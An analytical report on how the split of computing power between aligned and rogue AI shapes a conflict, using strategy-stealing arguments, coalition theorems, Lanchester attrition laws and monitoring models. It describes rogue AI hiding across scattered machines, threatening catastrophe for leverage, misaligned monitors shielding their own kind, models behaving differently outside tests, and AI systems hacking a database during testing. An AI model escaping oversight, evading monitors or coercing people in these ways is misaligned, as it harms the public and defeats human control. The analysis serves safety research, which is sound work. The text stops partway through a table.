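# How the share of compute held by aligned and misaligned AI affects who wins a conflict

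## The question, and what a share of compute means

Suppose that there are many AI systems, owned by many different people and organisations, and that most are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the humans responsible for them intend. A minority are misaligned and pursue goals that their developers and operators did not intend. Some of these act outside any human's control and are usually called rogue AI. Now suppose that the rogue and aligned systems come into open conflict over data centres, money, weapons, or whether the rogue systems keep running. The aligned side begins with more computing power. How much more does it need to win?

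Older writing on AI risk mostly did not address this question, because it pictured one superintelligent machine against humans with no AI of their own. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the classic picture but says the outcome "seems to depend critically on what it's up against". The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closer to addressing the question in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They suggest that humanity may survive among several, even if many are misaligned, so long as a "critical mass" is aligned. It is hard to say how large a critical mass has to be, and in what units to measure it.

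### Counting compute

Compute here means the computing hardware available to train and run AI systems. Most of it consists of AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, names Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Compute matters in a conflict because a side with more of it can run more AI systems. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than humans could still have the advantage if they outnumbered humans and had more resources.

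Chips vary considerably in computing power, so counting them is a misleading way to measure compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7's peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

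On this measure, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres were probably running about 16 million of them if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates that 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, a rogue AI that held 1% of the world's compute and acquired no more would hold about 0.4% a year later, so any stated share applies only to a particular date.

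Compute is used both to train AI models and to run them. Training a model takes weeks of calculation on a large cluster of chips. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and as many copies can run at once as the hardware allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

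In a conflict that lasts a few days, compute matters almost entirely for inference, since neither side has time to train a large model. Over a year, a side with spare training capacity could train and deploy a better one. A side with plenty of compute for inference can run more copies of its model or let each copy think for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have raised performance in the second way, by letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

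### From shares to ratios

A compute share is the fraction of all AI compute that one side controls. Dividing one side's share by the other's gives the ratio between them, so a split of 75% to 25% is 3 to 1. The table lists this ratio for several splits, along with how much hardware the rogue side would hold if the world total were 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Aligned share | Ratio, aligned to rogue | Rogue side's H100-equivalents |
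|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8 million |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 4 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1.6 million |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 160,000 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 16,000 |

The ratio between the two sides' compute rises faster as one side's share approaches 100%. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% moves the ratio from 1:1 to about 1.4:1, a modest edge, while the same gain from 90% to 99% multiplies the ratio by eleven.

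This report uses two splits as test cases throughout, 90 to 10 and 99 to 1. In both, the rogue side is a larger threat than its share may make it sound. With 10% of compute, it would have nearly as much hardware as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. With 1%, it would still have about one and a half times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* distinguishes between all the copies of a widely used model turning on their owners together, after long secret planning, and one person's instance going wrong by itself. A 90 to 10 split fits the coordinated case, while a single instance would start with far less than 1%.

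The ratio also depends on how compute is measured. H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training. Inference capacity can differ a lot from this measure because it also depends on memory and the speed of links between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents. If a rogue side held 10% of compute by specifications, and all its chips were Blackwells, it would have nearly 15% of agent-running capacity, or odds of about 6 to 1 against it. If none were Blackwells, it would have a little over 5%, or odds of about 17 to 1 against it. These capacities are also modelled, and when Epoch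 AI checked one Blackwell system with a real model, throughput was about half the calculated value.

Control of compute is harder to define than quantity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A rogue AI running on a rented chip can use it only until the owner notices and cuts the power, so its control is much weaker than if it held a guarded data centre.

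Not all compute outside the rogue side's control is available to the aligned side. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ranks advertisements and recommends videos, and it would play no part in a conflict until someone reassigned it. If the rogue side held 10% and only half of the remaining 90% were available to oppose it, the aligned side's advantage in usable compute would be 4.5 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

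### What counts as winning

"Winning" can mean at least four things, and the share that the aligned side needs is different for each.

The easiest standard to meet is keeping most of the world's resources. If each side ends up with the share it started with, any starting share over half is enough. An aligned side that begins with 90% meets the standard before the conflict starts and then has to keep its share above half.

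Containing the rogue AI means that it survives but cannot grow or do serious harm, much as piracy persists without threatening the existence of states. To contain it, the aligned side has to find and shut down hostile compute at least as fast as the rogue side acquires it. A large share of compute helps with the search, but a 99 to 1 advantage could still fail if the defenders took months to react, and 3 to 1 might be enough if they could switch off the right data centres in an hour.

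Destroying the rogue side means leaving no working copy anywhere. A model is a set of files that are easy to copy, so the last copy may be on a machine nobody has thought to check. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-playing exercise in Washington, based on the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players had the servers unplugged internationally. They took a few months of game time to lock things down properly, and by then the AI was on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to expand again.

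The players decided that result by their own judgement, so it is weak evidence about what a real AI could do. It does show that an aligned side's 99% share of compute counts as 99% only while that compute is running. As the essay points out, the players had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. A few hidden computers are a negligible fraction of the world's hardware, but they can be nearly all of the hardware still running advanced AI once everyone else has switched off.

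The most demanding standard is to prevent any catastrophe, meaning even one attack that kills a very large number of people. Suppose the aligned side has a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacks are independent. Over a hundred attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To reduce that to roughly 10%, the aligned side would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each attack. It could fail this test even while holding nearly all the world's compute and steadily driving back the rogue AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a related danger in drawn-out war between AI systems, where humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even though many of the systems are aligned.

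Some goals require a smaller aligned share than any of these. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humanity should prefer a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned or a large population of AIs of which 10% are aligned. They choose the population, because humanity would then be certain to have some advocates and because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. By that reasoning, a 10% aligned share might be enough for humans to survive with some say in events. The argument assumes that misaligned systems will bargain and won't all side against humans, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that persistent conflict could reverse their preference. In an open war between two camps, the case considered here, there would be little room to gain influence through coalitions.

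Suppose aligned AI holds 90% of the compute in a conflict and misaligned AI holds 10%. Two people can agree about every fact of that conflict and still disagree about whether 90% was enough, because one judges the outcome by who holds the data centres at the end and the other by whether a city was lost.

### Four views and the evidence behind them

Views on the share of compute needed to win fall into four groups. Some people expect influence to match resource share, so that 90% of the compute brings about 90% of the influence. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that aligned AIs can fight as hard for control as rogue ones, suggests this. Others expect the larger side to gain more than its share, as in Lanchester's laws of attrition, where a force's strength can grow with the square of its numbers. A third group expects the weaker side to gain more than its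 share because it can choose when and what to attack. A fourth thinks a small amount of stolen compute can be enough for a rogue AI, whatever the ratio, since it might grow or do irreparable damage before anyone stops it.

People disagree about that last possibility. The players in the Washington exercise found it plausible. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, thinks a single AI agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to gain control of the world. The commenter calls this extremely unlikely, given the gains from specialisation.

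Nobody has observed a conflict between aligned and rogue AI on any scale, so the evidence is indirect. Part of it comes from mathematical models, such as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. In their model, the first powerful AI overcomes the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Compute affects the outcome only through its effect on those times. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the attacker almost certainly wins. With an average lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, its chance falls to about 0.3%. The result depends almost entirely on inputs that, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say themselves, nobody can yet measure.

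Conflicts among humans and among animals provide real data, but they are an imperfect guide to conflicts between AIs because soldiers and ants cannot copy themselves onto captured equipment, as an AI could.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, mentions a recent incident in which two AI systems hacked into a company's database while being tested in July 2026. Cases like this show what AI systems will attempt and what ordinary defences let through, but they show much less about how a large aligned force would respond, because none was deployed. Tests are also limited as evidence because a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently once the test is over, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to make this distinction.

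## The view that influence follows resource share

The simplest of the four views is that each side's final share of influence will roughly match its initial share of resources. The usual argument for it comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can pursue influence the same way the AI does. Each of the hundred equal competitors can then expect about 1% of the total influence, so the 99 groups together should end up with about 99%.

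With a 90 to 10 split, there are nine groups instead of 99. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a later restatement, compares humanity to a hedge fund that has a million dollars and gives $100,000 of it to a competitor by mistake. If the fund splits the remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds, and each invests the way the competitor does, they should keep about 90% of the money no matter how clever the competitor is.

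Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of influence. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it refers to a player using a strategy that the opponent could have used.

If the assumption holds, the smaller side can match the larger only by using each unit of its resources more effectively. The break-even effectiveness, which is how many times more effective each unit must be for an even fight, then equals the larger side's resources divided by the smaller side's. A rogue AI with 10% of the world's compute would have to be nine times as effective per chip as opponents holding the rest, and one with 1% would have to be 99 times as effective.

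### Taylor's coalition argument

The symmetry step uses a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then give each player a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

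Let k be a whole number greater than one. Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows how the other players choose their actions, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

For the proof, suppose the minority has m players, at most 1/k of the total. The majority forms k − 1 groups of m players, and anyone left over can do anything. Each group picks its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, each group expects the same share of the prize as the minority. Counting the minority, there are k groups sharing at most the whole prize, so the minority expects at most 1/k of it, and the majority gets the rest. For example, with k = 10, an aligned side with 90% of the players can expect at least 90% of the prize.

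The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. When a coalition has between a half and two thirds of the players, k is 2 and it can count on only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post showed that no better guarantee is possible, because a majority in a symmetric game can win a smaller share of the prize than its share of the players.

A group with most of the resources can get less than a proportional share of the winnings, as in a game where five players each put in a dollar and choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour split the $5, and the rest get nothing. If two players ally and choose different colours, the other three lose everything when they all pick the same colour, and get $2.50 between them when they split two and one. The three put in 60% of the money and get back at most 50%. They do badly because the game rewards choosing differently from the majority.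 The same might be true of a conflict between AI systems, for instance if most of the aligned side ran copies of one model with the same security flaw.

The theorem sets a minimum for the larger side, and in some games a majority can do much better than its share. Taylor gives a game in which every player names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number divide the prize. A bare majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, while an outsider has only one chance in k of guessing it.

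How far this applies to a real conflict depends on the premises, of which symmetry is the most doubtful. In a war, it matters who already holds a data centre and who is hidden on a machine that nobody has searched. Taylor acknowledges that the best way to gain resources depends on things like an agent's location, so a coalition has to copy a method for turning its own situation into a plan. She considers it unclear how to extract that method from another agent's behaviour.

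The second premise is that the prize has a fixed size, so no player can destroy any of it. The argument also requires the majority to know the minority's policy. Taylor points out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof partly addresses this problem, because the members of each group only need to coordinate with one another and the majority never has to keep a secret across its whole membership. But the majority still has to know the minority's policy, which is hard if the minority is a rogue AI in hiding.

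The theorem is also about averages. If the conflict is winner-take-all and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, an aligned side with 90% of the resources wins 90% of the prize on average, but has a one in ten chance of losing everything. With 99%, that chance falls to one in a hundred. Someone could therefore fully accept the proportional view and still think 90% is far too little.

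### Why a majority can copy a minority

Christiano's argument is about flexible influence, which people can decide how to use later. The flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI may know exactly what it wants. Investing is the clearest example, since an aligned AI can invest just as a misaligned one would, with the profits going into a different bank account. Christiano thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources.

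Some strategies work by helping others instead of oneself. For example, an AI might prefer to trade with those who share its values, so that they all grow richer. Christiano says an agent can copy this strategy only if its own values are at least as common as those of the agent it is copying, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Aligned systems with 90% of the world's resources would have many partners to favour, while the misaligned 10% would have few and might not agree among themselves.

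Christiano admits that other strategies can't be copied at all. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, a manoeuvre might help only one set of values. The majority would respond by setting up a different parliament, but he isn't certain that this always works.

### Where the arithmetic changes

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Five, such as persuasion and the drift of human values over generations, have little to do with open conflict. The other six would change how much a 90% or 99% share is worth.

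He considers unsolved alignment the most important failure. If people can build very smart AI but can't give it their goals, then building one is a good plan only for an agent that wants something like paperclips. Any estimate of the split between aligned and rogue compute depends on the aligned part being aligned, so this failure would make the estimate wrong. If a third of the supposedly aligned 90% changed sides when fighting began, the actual split would be 60 to 40.

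A milder version is that alignment succeeds but makes AI systems somewhat less effective. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), describes an alignment tax, the extra disadvantage of having to point an AI at good goals. If safety measures made each aligned system a fifth less effective, a 9 to 1 advantage would shrink to 7.2 to 1, which is a small loss compared with the other failures on the list.

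The effect of human fragility is harder to quantify. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on, and the aligned side can't make the same threat. Christiano replies that machines may also be vulnerable in ways that people aren't, since they depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. As a last resort, people could go into storage until it was safe to revive them, though he thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary. Unless people are in storage, the aligned side has to use compute to protect them, which leaves less for the conflict.

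Threats to destroy the world are a stronger objection to the argument. Christiano imagines that 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and that the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split. The majority can't use the same strategy, because it doesn't want the world destroyed. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is, but could "imagine it being a big deal". A rogue side with 10% of compute would demand the same half as one with 1%, since the threat depends on the ability to carry it out, not on size. The ratio of compute then matters only while the majority can still keep the minority from gaining that ability. Such threats are also one reason some people think a single rogue AI is enough.

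A reckless agent, which doesn't mind a risk of wrecking the world, can also use productive but dangerous strategies that careful agents avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because it seems far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Carlsmith's talk gives the more extreme example of agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume, so they would burn an entire galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. They would refuse a truce that saved resources for both sides, whereas a paperclip maximiser would accept it because it wants to use the resources for something. Carlsmith leaves open whether to expect such values in reality, and whether the waste would make the locusts faster.

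The fifth case is that unaligned AIs may coordinate better than humans. Their goals may be easy to write down, so several of them could agree on an explicit compromise and act as one while humans are still arguing about who should run a joint project. The AIs would then form one efficient coalition, and humans might fail to form the 99 others needed for the argument to hold. Christiano replies that the advantage can't exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency, and that humans already have reasonable ways to cooperate when they all want flexible influence.

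Taylor's proof requires the aligned side to cooperate in groups, but no group has to be larger than the rogue side. In the 99 to 1 case, a single company could supply the hardware for a group. In the 90 to 10 case, each group would need nearly as much hardware as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Few companies have that much, so most of the nine groups would have to combine hardware that now belongs to many owners.

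The sixth case is unequal spending, which can arise because people care about many things besides the distant future. Christiano thinks that if an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on long-term influence, and humans with 99% spend only a tenth of theirs on it, the AI could well end up with about 10% of the influence. Its exact share of the spending would be 1/10.9, or 9.2%. The same behaviour would be much more dangerous if humans had a smaller majority.

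| Fraction the aligned side spends on the contest | Rogue influence from a 10% share | Rogue influence from a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 18% | 2% |
| A fifth | 36% | 5% |
| A tenth | 53% | 9% |

If the misaligned side uses all its resources in the contest, an aligned side with 90% of the total has to use at least a ninth of its own to stay level. If it uses only a tenth, it loses its majority in the contest. With 99% of the total, it stays ahead by using a little over 1% of its resources.

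Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and says that a majority could take it back, for example by taxing those who save. He also expects, though not confidently, that most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. That seems reasonable in an open war, since countries under attack usually spend more on defence. The danger is greater in the years before a war, when nobody thinks there is a contest. Economists describe a related effect, the paradox of power, in which a poorer side gains on a richer one by putting a larger share of its resources into the fight.

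If the advantage affects growth, it compounds instead of applying only once. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investment firm that triples its money every year while its rival only doubles it. If a rogue side grew at the faster rate and the aligned side at the slower one, a rogue side that began with 10% would overtake the aligned side in the sixth year, and one that began with 1% would do so in the twelfth. Increasing the aligned side's starting advantage elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1, therefore delays this by about six years.

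### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised the hardest challenge in the comments on Christiano's essay, asking whether an AI that defers to people can copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which means roughly that it lets its users correct it and keeps them in control. But users make mistakes, such as failing to see the point of complex or subtle plans. Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's judgement will take on those mistakes, and that an unaligned AI can exploit them.

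Dai illustrates this with chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that it is getting the better position, but knowing this doesn't help. The only remedy is to hand every move to their own program, one that plays simply to win, and then the human's opinions about how to win no longer affect the play.

Christiano answered that he pictures the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find its moves, rather than watching the rival and imitating them. The user would tell the AI something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than give it a narrow order such as to start a car company, and the AI would work out the details. By the user's preferences he means what the user would want after thinking it through, so a user who expected other agents' resources to be more useful would want the AI to gather those too.

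This didn't satisfy Dai, who suspected that Christiano meant narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Several rounds of clarification followed. Another participant listed six possible meanings of "short-term preferences", and Christiano eventually said he wouldn't have time to continue.

Christiano's answer holds up if people are willing to give very broad instructions and the AI is aligned well enough to be trusted with them. It is less convincing if people insist on understanding each step, which they might do even more if some AI systems had just turned on their owners. The aligned side would then have to choose between close supervision and keeping pace with the rogue AI. With a 9 to 1 advantage in compute, it would match the rogue side if its supervised systems were one ninth as effective per chip, but nobody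 has measured whether they would be.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two reasons the majority may fail to copy a strategy: it may not understand the strategy, or it may understand it but be unable to carry it out. Greater ability can partly make up for less understanding, and vice versa. A hedge fund without machine learning engineers gains little from hearing that its competitor has trained a large model, but it could copy the competitor if it had the source code and the data. A very able fund would need only the instruction to make as much money as possible. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, might therefore be useful for learning a misaligned system's strategies in enough detail to use them.

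### Copying a minority or stopping it

After discussing the eleven failures, Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is "a good enough approximation" to act on while studying how it fails. Dai suggested that the phrase really named the research goal of making the assumption true. Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, but he agreed that the goal could use a better name.

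A commenter who summarised the essay agreed that people with 99% of resources, solved alignment and no infighting would probably keep their 99%, but had trouble seeing how they would reach that position. The commenter usually worried about scenarios in which people deploy AI before solving alignment and the unaligned systems get most of the resources.

Christiano's last point is that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can "simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This supports the aligned side more than the symmetry argument does. Carlsmith likewise calls preventing or limiting the competition the classic answer when good values are at a disadvantage. Stopping the minority also helps in cases that copying can't handle, such as threats and locust-like values, as long as the majority acts early enough.

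People still use the assumption. A 2025 list of research projects on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence without a sudden takeover, links to *The strategy-stealing assumption*. So does the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which the leading AI company has two strong competitors only a month behind it. Resource shares matter more in that situation than when a single developer is far ahead.

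*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much enforcement a majority needs to stop a minority, though it doesn't use Christiano's term. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones grow faster unless someone holds them back. Monitors sometimes catch a misaligned variant and take away a fraction of its resources. The expected sanction is the probability of being caught multiplied by that fraction. If it is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to humans, misaligned variants spread even when they start out very rare, and an aligned majority of 99% only delays them.

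The starting share matters again if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, because misaligned monitors don't report their own kind. Mohseni finds that misaligned AI then takes over if its starting share is above a tipping point, which equals one minus the ratio of the share left to humans to the expected sanction when all monitors are honest. Suppose honest monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of what they have, for an expected sanction of 25%. If aligned AIs leave 20% to humans, the tipping point is 20%, and misaligned AI dies out whether it starts at 1% or 10% of the population. If they leave 24%, the tipping point falls to 4%, so misaligned AI still dies out if it starts at 1% but takes over if it starts at 10%.

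## The view that the larger side wins by more than its share

A majority could do much better than the proportional view predicts if all its units can attack the minority at once. The usual argument for this comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer whose 1916 work on air warfare gave equations for how two forces wear each other down. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, says these equations are widely used to calculate losses in combat models.

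The equations have two main versions. A force's strength is proportional to its numbers in the first and to the square of its numbers in the second. If rogue units are outnumbered 90 to 10, each must be nine times as effective as an opposing unit to make the fight even under the first version, and 81 times as effective under the second. Which version applies therefore matters more than most other facts about the conflict.

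### Aimed fire

Suppose side A has A units and side B has B units. A unit could be a soldier, an aircraft or a running copy of an AI model. Each unit on side A destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each unit on side B destroys *b*. These rates are the two sides' unit effectiveness. If every unit can find an enemy and fire at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing:

dA/dt = −bB

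dB/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which side A's numbers change. We can find the winner by multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so aA(dA/dt) equals bB(dB/dt). Since A² changes at a rate of 2A(dA/dt) and B² at a rate of 2B(dB/dt), aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, and the difference aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, side B runs out of units first.

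This view is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers (MacKay, 2005, *Lanchester combat models*). Doubling a side's numbers therefore quadruples its strength, while doubling its effectiveness only doubles it. In one of MacKay's examples, a force whose units are three times as effective as the enemy's still loses when the enemy has twice as many.

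The square comes from multiplying two advantages. Suppose 90 aligned units face 10 rogue ones, and each unit destroys one enemy every hundred hours. The aligned side fires nine times as many shots, at a force one ninth the size. In the first hour, the rogue side loses 9% of its units and the aligned side loses about 0.11%, a share 81 times smaller. After about eleven hours, the rogue side has no units left. The aligned side has the square root of 8,100 − 100, or about 89.4 units, having lost about 0.6.

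Under the square law, a rogue side outnumbered 99 to 1 would have to be 9,801 times as effective per unit to fight evenly. If that law described a conflict between AI systems, no plausible advantage in skill would give the rogue side much chance against an aligned side with 99% of the compute.

However, the law relies on strong assumptions. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), both forces must be exposed, every unit must be able to target the enemy, and neither side can receive reinforcements. A conflict between AI systems might violate all three assumptions.

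### Duels and area fire

If units fight one against one, the larger side can't use its extra units until one of the units fighting falls. Ten rogue units would face ten opponents at a time while the other 80 waited. The ratio of losses would depend only on how good each side's units were, and aA − bB would stay constant instead of aA² − bB². This is the linear law, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates with "ancient conditions", in which a battle is a series of duels.

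Blind fire at an area gives the same law for a different reason. Shells that land at random hit more targets when more targets are there, so a side's losses grow with its own numbers as well as the enemy's. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) writes this as

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB is constant. The larger side still fires nine times as many shells, but each enemy shell lands among nine times as many targets.

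| | 90 to 10 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's surviving units at equal effectiveness, square law | 89.4 | 98.99 |
| Majority's surviving units at equal effectiveness, linear law | 80 | 98 |
| Minority's break-even effectiveness, square law | 81 | 9,801 |
| Minority's break-even effectiveness, linear law | 9 | 99 |

The linear law gives the same break-even effectiveness as Christiano's argument about influence. Someone who holds the proportional view could therefore accept Lanchester's equations and expect AI conflicts to follow the linear law.

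Biologists draw the same distinction between kinds of animal fighting. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* contrasts battles in which spare members of the larger group wait until an opponent is free with battles in which they gang up on isolated enemies. Numbers can have a disproportionate effect only in the second kind of battle. *What Determines the Duration of War?*, which compares wars with fights between groups such as ant colonies, similarly says that a larger group's advantage grows linearly if it holds its extra members in reserve. A species or an army can therefore follow either law, depending on how it fights.

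### A majority that can't fight together

The majority can lose its squared advantage if its forces are divided, even when every shot is aimed. Suppose the 90 aligned units are split into nine groups of ten, and all ten rogue units can attack one group before the others arrive. If all units are equally effective, the first fight is even and leaves no survivors, so the aligned side has 80 units left, just as under the linear law.

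To defeat all nine groups in turn, the rogue side needs more strength than the nine groups have between them. Each group has a strength of a × 10², for a total of 900a, whereas a united force would have 8,100a. The rogue side's strength is 100b, so it wins if its units are more than nine times as effective as theirs. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal parts, which the enemy then fights one after another, divides its strength by N.

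| How the 90 units fight | Rogue side's break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Together | 81 |
| Three groups of 30 | 27 |
| Five groups of 18 | 16.2 |
| Nine groups of 10 | 9 |

MacKay gives the example of Hannibal at Cannae, whose tactics kept a larger Roman army from using all its men at once. Dividing its forces doesn't hurt the larger side if the smaller side has to divide as well, since two identical battles at half the size have the same result as one large battle. The larger side is in danger if it has to divide while the smaller side stays together.

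If the majority fought as nine separate groups, as in Christiano's argument, it would lose all of the extra advantage that the square law gives the larger side. Aligned AI systems would begin the conflict divided, because they belong to competing companies and to governments that don't trust one another. If five companies held equal shares of the aligned side's compute and each defended only itself, the rogue side would need to be about 16 times as effective, rather than 81 times.

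Idle hardware reduces the advantage for a similar reason. If only half of the aligned side's 90% were available to fight, the break-even effectiveness under the square law would fall from 81 to about 20. The other half might still provide some help. MacKay considers an army whose fighting units become more effective in proportion to the number of support units per fighting unit, and which is therefore strongest with half its units in support. Compute that repairs software or keeps the electricity grid running could act as support in the same way.

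A very capable minority may also prevent a united majority from using its numbers. MacKay describes a small, technologically superior force surrounded by so many enemies that it never lacks a target. The enemies get in one another's way, so each member of the small force falls at a fixed rate however many opponents it has. Suppose each of the ten rogue units is 27 times as effective as each of the 90 aligned ones. Under the square law, the aligned side wins with about 73 units left. Under MacKay's equations for the crowded battle, it has only 20 left by the time the rogue side is down to five. Even if all 20 could aim freely from then on, the five rogue units would beat them.

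### More copies or better ones

The square law makes it important to separate how many units a side has from how good they are. According to MacKay, some military courses have taught officers to count a tank as, say, 30 soldiers and add it to the headcount. He argues that this is a mistake because numbers matter more than effectiveness under the law, and the conversion counts a tank's greater effectiveness as extra numbers.

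Counting compute in H100-equivalents can lead to the same mistake. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. If it runs 2.3 times as many copies of an AI model as an H100, the conversion is correct, and under the square law a force of TPUv7s is about 5.3 times as strong as a force of the same number of H100s. If it runs the same number of copies, each 2.3 times as fast, the force is only 2.3 times as strong.

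A side could also use its compute to let each copy think for longer. If every copy thinks for four times as long, the side can run only a quarter as many. This is worthwhile only if each copy becomes more than 16 times as effective under the square law, or more than four times as effective under the linear law. A side that expected a square-law conflict would therefore prefer many quick, ordinary copies, unless ordinary copies couldn't do the task at all.

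MacKay shows that a modeller can count individual soldiers or whole platoons without changing the predicted winner, as long as a platoon fights no better than the sum of its soldiers. Similarly, it shouldn't matter whether a unit is one copy of an AI or a thousand. If a thousand copies working together achieve more than a thousand times as much as one, the modeller has to treat the extra as higher effectiveness.

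### An enemy in hiding

The square law assumes that both sides can see each other. In a guerrilla war only one side can, and Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, adapted Lanchester's equations to this case. The guerrillas can see the regular army and aim at it. The regulars fire blindly at places where guerrillas might be, so they hit more when more are there. With R regulars and G guerrillas, the equations are

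dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Here *g* is the rate at which one guerrilla destroys regulars, and *r* is the rate at which one regular's blind fire hits any particular guerrilla. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dG = g/(rR), or rR dR = g dG. Integrating both sides shows that rR² − 2gG stays constant, so the regulars win only if rR² exceeds 2gG.

The regulars' numbers are still squared, which seems to favour them, but r can be extremely small. If the guerrillas become 100 times harder to find, r falls by a factor of 100, and the regulars need ten times as many troops to make up for it.

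Suppose ten rogue AI units are hiding among 10,000 computers. Each aligned unit checks computers at random, as quickly as a rogue unit destroys aligned ones. A check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any particular rogue unit, so r is g divided by 10,000. The aligned side then needs more than about 447 units to win, which is the square root of 2 × 10,000 × 10.

| Computers to search | Aligned units needed against 10 hidden ones | Aligned share of all units |
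|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 447 | 98% |
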